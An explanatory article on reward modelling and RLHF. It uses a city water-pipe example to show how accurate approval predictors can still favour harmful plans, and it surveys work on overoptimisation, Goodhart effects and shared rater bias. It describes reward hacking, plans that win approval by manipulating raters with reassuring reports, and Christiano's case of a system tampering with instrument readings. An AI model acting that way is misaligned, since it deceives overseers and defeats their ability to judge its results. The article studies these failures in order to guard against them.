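# Training an AI to predict how humans will rate policies, and whether predicted approval tracks long-term human interests

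## How an AI is trained to predict ratings, and how the predictions are used

Reward modelling is a machine learning method for training a system towards a goal that nobody can write down exactly. People rate samples of what the system does, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The predictions are then used in place of human ratings, because people could never rate everything themselves. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. In principle, the same method could guide decisions of any size, up to the choice of a law. It would then matter a great deal whether predicted approval matches people's long-term interests, because people can like a plan today and be harmed by it fifteen years later.

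A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible reply to a prompt, and a robot's policy gives its next movement based on its sensor readings. A public policy, such as "replace any water main older than eighty years", is a policy whose agent is a government or an institution. A *rating* is a number or a comparison that a person, the *rater*, gives to say how good a policy or a sample of its behaviour is. A *rating predictor*, which machine-learning researchers usually call a reward model, is a model that outputs the rating a person would give. Its *prediction error* is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on a stated set of cases. *Predicted approval* is the predictor's output when someone uses it to measure how good a policy is.

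*Long-term interests* are what is good for people over years or decades, whether or not they would say so now. Philosophers disagree about what that is (happiness, the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as health that count whatever anyone wants). The method takes no side, and none of its formulas contains a term for long-term interests. Any connection between a high predicted rating today and a good life decades from now must therefore come from the people who rate the policies.

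### Fitting a predictor to ratings

A city council with old water pipes could repair them now, postpone the repair, or postpone it and publish reassuring reports about their condition. The council would like to know how residents would rate each option, but it cannot ask all of them about every plan.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. Someone first has to produce things to rate, such as pairs of chatbot replies, clips of a robot or, for the city, descriptions of plans. Engineers often repeat the steps many times, because the updated policy does things the first raters never saw.

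Raters can answer with scores. Suppose three residents give "repair now" 40, 55 and 70 out of 100. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is usually the average of the squared differences between the prediction and each score. A prediction of 60 misses by 20, 5 and 10, so the loss is (400 + 25 + 100) / 3 = 175. A prediction of 55 misses by 15, 0 and 15, so the loss is (225 + 0 + 225) / 3 = 150. No other single number does better, because the mean of the scores always minimises squared error. The loss stays above zero only because the residents disagree and one number cannot match all their scores. If the council wants to predict the residents' average score, a prediction of 55 has zero error.

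Many projects ask for comparisons instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The standard way to learn from comparisons goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The predictor gives each option a hidden score. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

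P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If two policies have equal scores, the predictor gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A policy that scores one unit higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores three units higher has a 95 per cent chance. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the rater's choice. If the predictor gives "postpone" a score of 1.2 and "repair now" a score of 0.2, it assigns a probability of 0.731 to a resident preferring postponement. The loss is then −ln 0.731 = 0.31 if the resident does prefer postponement, and −ln 0.269 = 1.31 if the resident prefers the repair. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total loss over all comparisons. With 73 in 100 residents preferring postponement, a gap of about one unit fits best, and a wider gap would raise the loss.

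Adding 10 to both scores does not change the formula's result, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note. A predictor trained only on comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a choice between two good plans from a choice between two ruinous ones.

### Reporting, picking and training

The mildest use of a predictor is to inform people who still make the decision themselves. For example, a council might see that a pipe repair is predicted to be unpopular, but repair the pipes anyway and spend more on explaining why. A wrong forecast does harm here only to the extent that people rely on it.

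A computer can also pick the option with the highest predicted rating. In one version, which language-model developers call best-of-N sampling, the model writes N replies to a prompt, the predictor scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy that wrote the replies. A larger N makes it more likely that one of the replies is very good, but Liu and colleagues warn that it also makes it more likely that one scores well because of a flaw in the predictor.

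Developers can go further and train another model to score highly. The model produces behaviour, the predictor scores it, and reinforcement learning (adjustment by trial and error towards more of a numerical reward) makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The usual objective is

average predicted rating − τ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and τ sets how strictly training holds the model back. Without that second term the model can drift into behaviour that exploits the predictor's weaknesses. Picking from a list at least leaves the council with a list that somebody can read. A trained model generates options that nobody wrote down beforehand.

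*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how Meta's Llama 3 team in 2024 used a reward model only to filter sampled replies, then trained on the replies that passed, repeating this for six rounds. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the policy itself as the rating predictor instead of training a separate one. It scores a reply by how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, and fits those scores to human comparisons with the logistic loss given above.

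Minimising prediction error and maximising predicted approval are different objectives that are often confused. Minimising error means adjusting the predictions for a fixed set of plans until they match people's ratings. If people rate a plan 20, a predictor that outputs 20 has no error on that plan and gains nothing by outputting a higher number. Maximising predicted approval means changing the plans to get a higher score from a fixed predictor. The score can rise because the plan is good, because the predictor is wrong about the raters, or because the raters are wrong about the plan, and the objective does not distinguish between these causes.

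The danger depends on both how accurate the predictor is and how its predictions are used. If a council uses a superb predictor to choose among three published plans, there is little risk of a surprising outcome. The risk is much greater if a mediocre predictor supplies the reward for a powerful optimiser. Even a small average error can then lead to a bad choice, because searching for high predicted ratings tends to turn up the cases where the error is large.

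### From a 2014 proposal to a research agenda

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed an agent that acts on predicted approval by taking whichever action it expects its overseer would rate highest after long consideration. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the design. Christiano considered several ways to define approval and was least comfortable with learning it from labelled examples, which looked promising to him but not fit for high stakes. Machine learning researchers nevertheless adopted that approach.

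In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues implemented that approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training two neural networks, a policy and a predictor, at the same time. The policy played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot, and reinforcement learning trained it to increase the sum of the rewards the predictor assigned. The program showed a human contractor pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The contractor marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The predictor's score for a clip was the sum of its scores for the moments in it, and they trained the predictor with a logistic loss to fit these sums to the contractor's answers. Each new batch of answers improved the predictor and so changed the rewards, which changed the policy's behaviour in the next clips.

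The researchers adjusted the loss by assuming that a person answers at random a tenth of the time. Without that assumption, if the predictor puts two clips 10 units apart and the contractor presses the wrong button by accident, the loss for that one answer is about 10, as much as some thirty correct answers at a gap of one unit. With it, every answer has a probability of at least 5 per cent, so the loss for one answer never exceeds about 3. This limits the effect of random slips but doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share.

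The method needed only half an hour to five hours of human time per experiment, with contractors taking three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the true score. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Enduro, a driving game, training with human raters worked better than standard training with the real score, because the raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no score existed, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

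These results are good evidence that a machine can learn a person's goal through a predictor when the person can see what matters in two seconds of video. They are much weaker evidence about goals whose results take longer to appear. Christiano and colleagues note that their formula applies no discounting, which amounts to assuming that the rater does not care when things happen within a clip. That assumption is harmless over two seconds, but over twenty years the weight a rater gives to later events could determine the rating.

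*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research agenda based on this method. Its main idea is to have the predictor learn what to achieve and the policy learn how to achieve it. Developers can then examine the goal separately from the behaviour, and switch to a more capable agent without learning the goal again. Reinforcement learning works out which actions led to which outcomes, so the user doesn't have to. The agenda assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.

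Both assumptions are reasonable for a summary or a robot arm. Leike and colleagues present the agenda as a set of open questions, with no guarantee of success. They leave aside whose preferences the agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences, but a city has to address both questions. The second assumption also becomes doubtful for a city, since a resident would have to wait twenty years to evaluate the outcome of a pipe policy.

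### What predicted ratings do in 2026

Predicted human ratings are no longer the main signal used to train language models. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest version November 2026), describes RLHF as one component of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests and a format. Preference training mostly adjusts the model to preferences about style and other hard-to-quantify tastes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then improves performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Lambert and Timbers describe a shift from a single pipeline in 2022, in which a reward model was the only source of reward, to the recipes of 2026, in which many laboratories train several specialist models and merge them.

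AI graders are the other recent development. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists them alongside human feedback and automatic checks as a source of reward, useful for open-ended tasks but heavily dependent on the quality of the grader. Such a grader typically works from a rubric, a list of written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic formula, a weighted sum of the reply's scores on each criterion. A reader can inspect the criteria, whereas a single predicted rating comes with no reasons. In principle a city could add "leaves the pipes sound in twenty years" to a rubric to cover something residents neglect, though the grader would still have to judge it from a description. An AI grader that only picks the better of two replies is closer to the old design. Liu and colleagues treat it as a substitute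 for the human comparison, which makes it another rating predictor.

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes in unusual detail how the sources of reward combine. The company trained three specialist models. The one for mathematics and science learned from known answers and test cases, and the one for software and tool use learned from tests supplemented by AI judges. The third, for helpfulness and safety, used predicted human ratings. A reward model trained only on human annotators' judgements reads several replies side by side and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each. The reward is the probability it assigns to a 5. Microsoft AI chose this because it made training steadier, but a reply that the reward model is certain will get a 4 receives no more reward than one it is certain will get a 1. So even with a single predictor, training can maximise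 something other than the rating the predictor was trained to predict.

At Microsoft AI, a reply that a safety judge marks as a violation gets the minimum reward, however high its predicted approval. A weighted average could have given such a reply a respectable total, since an audit found that the reward model gave scores of 3 or more to 87.8 per cent of the replies that broke the company's safety rules. AI graders with rubrics tended to push replies towards greater length and more decoration, so the engineers used the human-trained reward model and automatic length checks to limit this.

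When the company merged the specialists, material for helpfulness and safety made up a third of the training examples but only 2 per cent of the text, so predicted ratings play a small part by volume. They matter most when there is no known correct answer to check against, as with a choice whose results won't be known for twenty years.

### A perfect prediction and the wrong pipes

Suppose the city's predictor now predicts the residents' average rating of each plan exactly. The last column of the table scores each plan's effect on residents over twenty years, also from 0 to 100. Nobody in a real city would have these scores, which are given here as part of the example.

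| Policy | Residents' rating today | Prediction | Value over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 55 | 55 | 80 |
| Postpone | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Postpone and publish reassuring reports | 80 | 80 | 20 |

Residents dislike dug-up streets and higher bills, so the repair scores worst. The reports make residents content, so nobody saves money or prepares for burst mains. A system that picks the policy with the highest predicted rating chooses postponement with reports. Its *regret*, the shortfall from the best available policy by the standard that matters, is 80 − 20 = 60, the worst result on this list, even though the prediction error is zero. A less accurate predictor that gave postponement with reports a rating of 50 instead of 80 would be off by 10 points on average, but the city would then postpone without reports, and the regret would fall to 40.

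The damage depends on how the predictions are used. A council that only reads the forecast can see that repairs are unpopular and still order them. A model that learns to draft plans with high predicted ratings could do more harm than it would by picking the bottom row. It could learn that reassuring reports raise the predicted rating of almost any plan, and add them to unrelated plans such as the school budget.

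Predicted approval can differ from long-term interests even when the predictions are accurate. Prediction error measures the gap between predicted and actual ratings, which is zero here. But residents underrate the repair by 25 points and overrate plain postponement by 30, relative to their long-term interests. More data of the same kind would not correct this, since the predictor already matches the residents' ratings. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a reward model learns from human approval rather than from a measure of what is truly desirable, so a policy can exploit the difference.

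The remaining gap appears when the system alters the ratings themselves. The pipes go unrepaired in both the second and third rows, but in the third the value is 20 points lower and the rating is 10 points higher, because the reports changed the raters. An accurate predictor accounts for that change, so it ranks the reports first.

Testing a predictor on new ratings can reveal only the first of these failures. To detect that residents misjudge their interests, the city would need evidence of how people fare, such as records from places that postponed repairs twenty years ago. To detect that the reports are driving the ratings, it would need to know how residents would have rated the same pipes without the reports.

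## Why a small average error can still produce a bad choice

In the pipe example, the predictor was perfect and the residents were mistaken. Suppose instead that the residents judge every plan correctly and the predictor is slightly wrong about their ratings. We then measure regret using their actual ratings. Even if the predictor misses by only a fraction of a point on average, regret can exceed that, because the search picks the plan with the highest predicted rating, and the error on that plan can be much larger than the average.

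### When no error is large

Suppose no prediction misses the actual rating by more than e points. The chosen plan's actual rating is then at most e points below its prediction. The best plan has a prediction no higher than the chosen plan's, and its actual rating is at most e points above that prediction. So

rating of the chosen plan ≥ rating of the best plan − 2e,

and the regret is at most 2e. Say residents would give repair 60 and postponement 51, and no prediction is off by more than 5. If the predictor gives repair 55 and postponement 56, the city postpones and loses 9 points, close to the limit of 10.

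This guarantee holds no matter how many plans the system searches. But to rely on it, the city would have to know the predictor's largest error across every plan the system might consider, which would mean asking residents about all of them. Tests of a predictor measure its average error on a sample instead.

### One bad plan in a million

Suppose a predictor is exactly right about all but one of a million plans, and it rates that one 100 when residents would rate it 0. If all the plans are equally likely to appear in a test, the mean error is only 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 points. A test on 10,000 randomly drawn plans would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the bad plan, but a system that searches all million for the highest prediction would choose it. If residents would rate the best plan 95, the regret from that choice is 95 points.

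The general form compares how often the chosen policy and the training data visit each case, where a case is anything the predictor scores, such as a plan, a chatbot's reply or a moment in a robot's run. Let C be the largest value of

(how often the chosen policy visits a case) / (how often the training data visit it).

Then the average error under the chosen policy is at most C times the average error on the training data. In the example, C is a million and the average training error is 0.0001, so the bound is 100. If a certain reply makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples and the new policy gives it half the time, an error on that reply counts 5,000 times as heavily as it did in the test. If the training data contain no such reply, C is infinite and a low test error puts no limit on the error under the new policy. A bound on regret needs two terms of this kind, one for overrating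 the chosen policy and one for underrating the best one.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a sharper version. The true gain from selecting among candidates differs from the predicted gain by at most

(spread of the errors) × (distance moved).

The spread is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates. An error that all candidates share doesn't add to it, because such an error doesn't affect which candidate is chosen. The distance is zero if every candidate keeps its original probability, and about 16 if all the probability goes to one candidate out of 256. For the million plans, the spread is 0.1 and the distance is about 1,000, so multiplying them gives 100 again. Bakshi and Bose also show that if the errors might vary as much across the candidates as the predicted scores do, no way of choosing among them guarantees any gain over a random pick.

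### Why the winner's score is too high

The chosen plan can be much worse than predicted even without a single disastrous error. Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the predictor adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same mean and variance. The predicted scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan has a predicted score of about 4.6. Its true value is only about 2.3, because value and error vary equally and so each contributes half of a high score on average.

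Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When value and error both average zero,

expected true value = predicted score × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true values and E the variance of the errors. If E were a quarter instead of 1, the winner would have a predicted score of 3.6 and a true value of 2.9.

| Plans searched | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true value | Best true value available | Regret |
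|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.4 |

Searching still helps here because the true value of the chosen plan keeps rising, but the disappointment and the regret rise too. The errors average zero over all the plans but 2.3 over the plans that win such searches. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

This predictor would put 75 per cent of randomly drawn pairs in the right order, which is respectable by the standards of the field. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gives 60 to 75 per cent as the usual maximum for reward models on comparisons held back from training, though part of the shortfall from 100 per cent comes from noise in the human answers.

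### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors have light tails, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. With heavy tails, as in financial returns, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. An extremely high sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one huge component, whereas with light tails it is more likely to come from two fairly large ones.

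*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses selection when value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the predicted score required for selection rises, the average true value of the policies that qualify tends towards the average over all policies. In the normal example, true value accounted for half of a high score, but here its share shrinks towards zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

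The usual safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, can fail in this situation. Suppose the starting policy has a probability of 1/x³ of producing a case with a predicted score above x. A new policy could behave the same way 99 per cent of the time and produce cases that score above 1,000 the other 1 per cent. Its average predicted score would rise by more than 10. Such cases had a probability of one in a billion under the starting policy, so the divergence is about 0.01 × ln(10,000,000), or roughly 0.15 after a small correction. Producing cases that score above a million one time in 100,000 would raise the average just as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003. The policy can therefore reach any average score while keeping the divergence below any chosen limit, and it may be no more useful than the original. If the scores followed a standard normal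 distribution, producing scores above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases would mean a divergence of about 5,000, and any sensible penalty would prevent it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if error has light tails and is independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. One of their examples shows why independence matters. In it, a predictor is exactly right about outstanding and terrible plans but erratic about middling ones. Its errors have light tails and average zero for plans of every quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling plans that the predictor happens to overrate, so a hard search tends to select a middling plan.

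To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for texts that it would score too highly also found little to exploit. Using the best text found in 1 per cent of replies would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of over 13. These results suggest that the errors have light tails, although the search covered only a small fraction of the possible texts.

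A rating scale with fixed ends rules out infinite scores, but if the scale stops at 0, a burst water main and a poisoned water supply may get the same rating. A system trained on those ratings would not learn from them to take more care to avoid the poisoning.

### What happens as optimisation continues

Human ratings are too expensive to measure this effect in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the predictors and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' replies.

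The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small predictor's score went on rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the curves:

- best-of-N sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later damage. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after searches over up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches over up to 60,000.

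Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors the true value always rises with the predicted score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to unfamiliar cases. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a predictor may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger predictors had a smaller β, so the fall was slower. A larger policy model started from a higher score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

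The problem also arises in methods that don't use a separate predictor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, when GPT-4's verdicts are the gold standard.

More ratings allow a longer search, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

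√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The reason for the logarithm is that M comparisons involve at most 2M options, and the data give no grounds for preferring any option outside that set. The most that the ratings can buy is therefore the best of 2M draws, which rises very slowly with M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The permitted divergence should grow in step with log M, since a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one invites overoptimisation.

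Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm fit the scores almost as well, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support this exact formula.

All these experiments measure how far a policy drifts from the gold model. As Gao and colleagues point out, they don't measure any difference between the raters' labels and what people really want.

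### Accuracy on a test set

Developers usually judge a predictor by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as the raters did. Lambert and Calandra criticise the assumption that a more accurate predictor leads to a better policy, and call the gap between the two goals "objective mismatch".

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it produces. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for testing the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the tested model's accuracy with the share of the available gain that its policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that accuracy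 ranked the policies perfectly. Accuracy is therefore informative, but models with similar accuracy led to policies that achieved quite different shares of the gain.

The most informative test pairs compared a middling reply with a poor one for best-of-N, and an excellent reply with a middling one for reinforcement learning, which optimises more strongly. A test is most useful when it covers the quality of behaviour that the optimiser will reach.

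A predictor can be perfectly accurate and still train a policy badly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a predictor correctly ranks three plans but scores them 50.00, 50.01 and 50.02. Someone picking the top-scoring plan would get the best one. But reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward to determine which behaviour to make more frequent, and here the differences are tiny. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of the rewards across the policy's likely outputs. If that variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

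They also prove that, for a simplified kind of policy, training on a perfectly accurate predictor can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that orders almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate predictor still rates some good, likely output well above the rest. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a predictor whose scores varied more sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. The right predictor also depends on the policy, because scores that separate one model's typical outputs may hardly separate another's. This failure differs from overoptimisation in that the policy improves too slowly rather than getting worse.

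### Robots that plan with predicted ratings

Bakshi and Bose studied what happens when a simulated robot searches for highly rated actions. At every step, the planner generates 256 noisy variations of a plan from a policy trained to imitate earlier behaviour. Each variation is 20 actions long, and a predictor trained on human or simulated comparisons scores it. The planner averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. A setting called the temperature controls how much the highest scores dominate the average, and so how strongly the planner optimises for them.

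The planner usually beat the copied policy when it used the true reward, but when it used a learned predictor, searching harder usually lowered the true score. In one test, the predictor for a simulated running robot had learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers, and the robot's true score fell from 480 under gentle search to 262 under hard search. When the planner used the true reward, the same robot's score rose from 884 to 980.

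The most accurate predictor in the study gave the worst result. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing the true scores, and agreed with the true order in 97.6 per cent of the pairs with a clear winner. Trained on these answers, the predictor was 97 per cent accurate on held-out pairs. Under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, but the copied policy opened it every time. In the episode Bakshi and Bose illustrate, the arm pulled at the air in front of the handle.

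The problem seems to come from the 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. These pairs don't count towards accuracy, but the planner was choosing among slight variations of one plan, so the order of nearly equal options mattered. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true score, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs with a clear winner, it never opened the drawer, even though those pairs were also in the true order.

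Ordinary tests did not reveal which predictors were safe. One drawer predictor had 88 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true scores. A predictor for a hopping robot had a correlation of just 0.08 on the recorded data but 0.66 on the proposals. In a task with a sliding window, hard search helped however few labels the predictor had learned from. The tasks are simulated and the predictors small, so the figures may not carry over to other systems. The reason to test predictors on the planner's candidates comes from the error bound itself, which depends only on the errors on those candidates.

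### Staying close to known behaviour

Bakshi and Bose compared several remedies under hard search. The table gives average true scores.

| Method | Running robot, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no planning | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, no remedy | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
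| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated limit on the search | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The calibrated limit is based on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, with each pair ranked by true score. The share of pairs that the predictor orders correctly is used to estimate how large its errors are on the proposals the planner chooses between. The larger the estimated errors, the less the planner searches. For the predictor trained on human labels, the estimated errors were so large that the planner did not search at all.

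This was the safest remedy they tried, but the robot still did worse than the copied policy in all four columns, so it would have done better without planning. The remedy also lost some of the gain from searching in the window task. A real robot would need a person to rank the 100 pairs, and the choice of person mattered. When the researcher whose labels had trained the drawer predictor also did the ranking, the robot relied too heavily on the predictor and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's ranking, the robot barely searched and succeeded in all 10.

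Language-model developers more often use the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. A gentler variant of best-of-N draws one of the N replies at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that this reduces overoptimisation, especially when the predictor is poor. With a good predictor, the randomness reduces the benefit of choosing among replies.

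Any limit on how far a system's proposals can depart from past behaviour also excludes good policies that differ greatly from it. If a city has always financed repairs from one-off bonds, a system held close to the city's past plans is unlikely to propose a permanent repair fund, however highly residents would rate it.

### Distrusting uncertain scores

Pessimism means ranking options by a cautious estimate instead of the best guess. One common method trains several predictors, called an ensemble, and subtracts a penalty when their predictions differ. Suppose five predictors give a familiar plan 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72, and an unusual plan 40, 85, 90, 90 and 95. The unusual plan has the higher average, 80 against 70. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the unusual plan to about 60 and the familiar plan to about 69, so the familiar plan ranks first.

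This is the cautious ensemble in the table. It worked well for the drawer with simulated labels, where the unprotected planner had moved the arm into positions the data never covered. The five predictors disagreed about those positions, so the penalty kept the arm away from them. The ensemble did little for the running robot and nothing for the plate. Predictors that learn from the same labels share many mistakes, and when all five make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to penalise. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement understated the true spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

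Training five predictors takes more computation than training one, and the penalty also lowers the scores of options that are merely new. In the example, residents might really have given the unusual plan a 90.

### Rating the current favourites

The most direct remedy is to ask people to rate the plans with the highest predicted scores. In the million-plan example, one new rating of the winner would reveal the 100-point error. In the example with normal errors, the city could ask residents to rate the ten plans with the highest predicted scores out of 1,000, then choose the one they rate best. The expected true value of the chosen plan would rise from 2.3 to about 3.0, closing most of the gap to the best available plan, which is worth 3.2.

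Bakshi and Bose tried this with the drawer. They split 500 simulated labels evenly between recorded data and episodes the planner had produced. Under hard search, the average true score rose from 504 to 834, and to 975 when they also used a cautious ensemble. The score of 975 was higher than the copied policy's 898 and equal to the result from 2,000 labels on recorded data.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) turns the idea into a procedure for correcting hand-written rewards. A reward for high average speed, for example, can lead self-driving cars to block motorway on-ramps. The method trains a policy on the flawed reward, collects comparisons between its behaviour and that of a trusted reference policy, and learns a correction to the reward. The correction is designed to leave the reward unchanged where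 it already agrees with a comparison. Where they conflict, it favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one, on the assumption that most harmful errors are overratings. The cycle then repeats with the corrected reward. In tests with a simulated rater on tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat every alternative tested and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

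People have to spend time on new ratings in every round, and later rounds raise the gold score by less. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds with new ratings adds βd log k to the gold score, assuming the coefficients in their formula for reinforcement learning stay constant. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. People also have to judge behaviour they haven't seen before, and if they misjudge it, the predictor learns their mistake.

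## What an accurate predictor copies from the people who rate

In the pipe example, the city chose a bad plan by relying on a predictor that made no errors. A perfect predictor reproduces whatever the raters' answers have in common, including their shared mistakes.

### Noise cancels but shared bias stays

Let each resident's rating of a plan be the sum of three parts:

rating = true value + bias + noise.

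The true value is the plan's effect on residents over twenty years. The bias is the same for every resident, while the noise varies between residents and averages zero. In the pipe example, the repair had a true value of 80 and an average rating of 55, so its bias was −25.

Let m be the average rating given everything the predictor can see about a plan. For any prediction f,

average of (rating − f)² = average of (rating − m)² + (m − f)².

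No prediction can change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if f equals m, which for the repair is 80 − 25 = 55. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 ratings is typically about 2 points away from 55, and the average of 10,000 about 0.2. With more ratings, the city becomes more certain of an estimate that is still 25 points too low. Changing the loss doesn't correct this, because minimising the absolute error leads to the median rating, and fitting comparisons leads to scores that reproduce how often raters prefer each option.

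A bias that lowered every plan's rating by 25 points would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. Biases that differ between plans can change the ranking, such as −25 for the repair and +60 for postponement with reassuring reports. In the earlier search over 1,000 plans, prediction error led to a winner with a predicted value of 4.6 but a true value of 2.3. A bias that residents share has the same effect if it varies as much between plans, even if the predictor is perfect. Asking residents to rate the leading plans no longer helps, because they would also rate the winner 4.6.

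Averaging can also hide what only a few raters know. If five residents rate postponement 76 and a sixth, a water engineer, correctly rates it 40, the average is 70. A predictor given only the plan treats the engineer's rating as noise.

### Looking good and being good

In 2018 Christiano described a powerful system built on predicted ratings and argued that it would be unsafe. One model predicts what cameras and other instruments will record after a sequence of actions. People score such sequences along with the predicted recordings, and a second model learns to predict their scores. A policy then searches for the sequences with the highest predicted scores, much as the program AlphaZero searches for good moves in chess or Go. Christiano offered this design as a benchmark whose performance safer alternatives would have to match.

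As the system improves, people can no longer follow the reasons for its individual actions, so they can judge only whether the results look good in recordings, which show a narrow view of the world. A plan can score well by improving the world or by controlling what the instruments record, and controlling the recordings is often easier because it has to satisfy far fewer constraints. For example, a working pressure gauge shows a healthy reading only if the main is sound, but anyone who can tamper with the gauge can produce the same reading with a damaged main.

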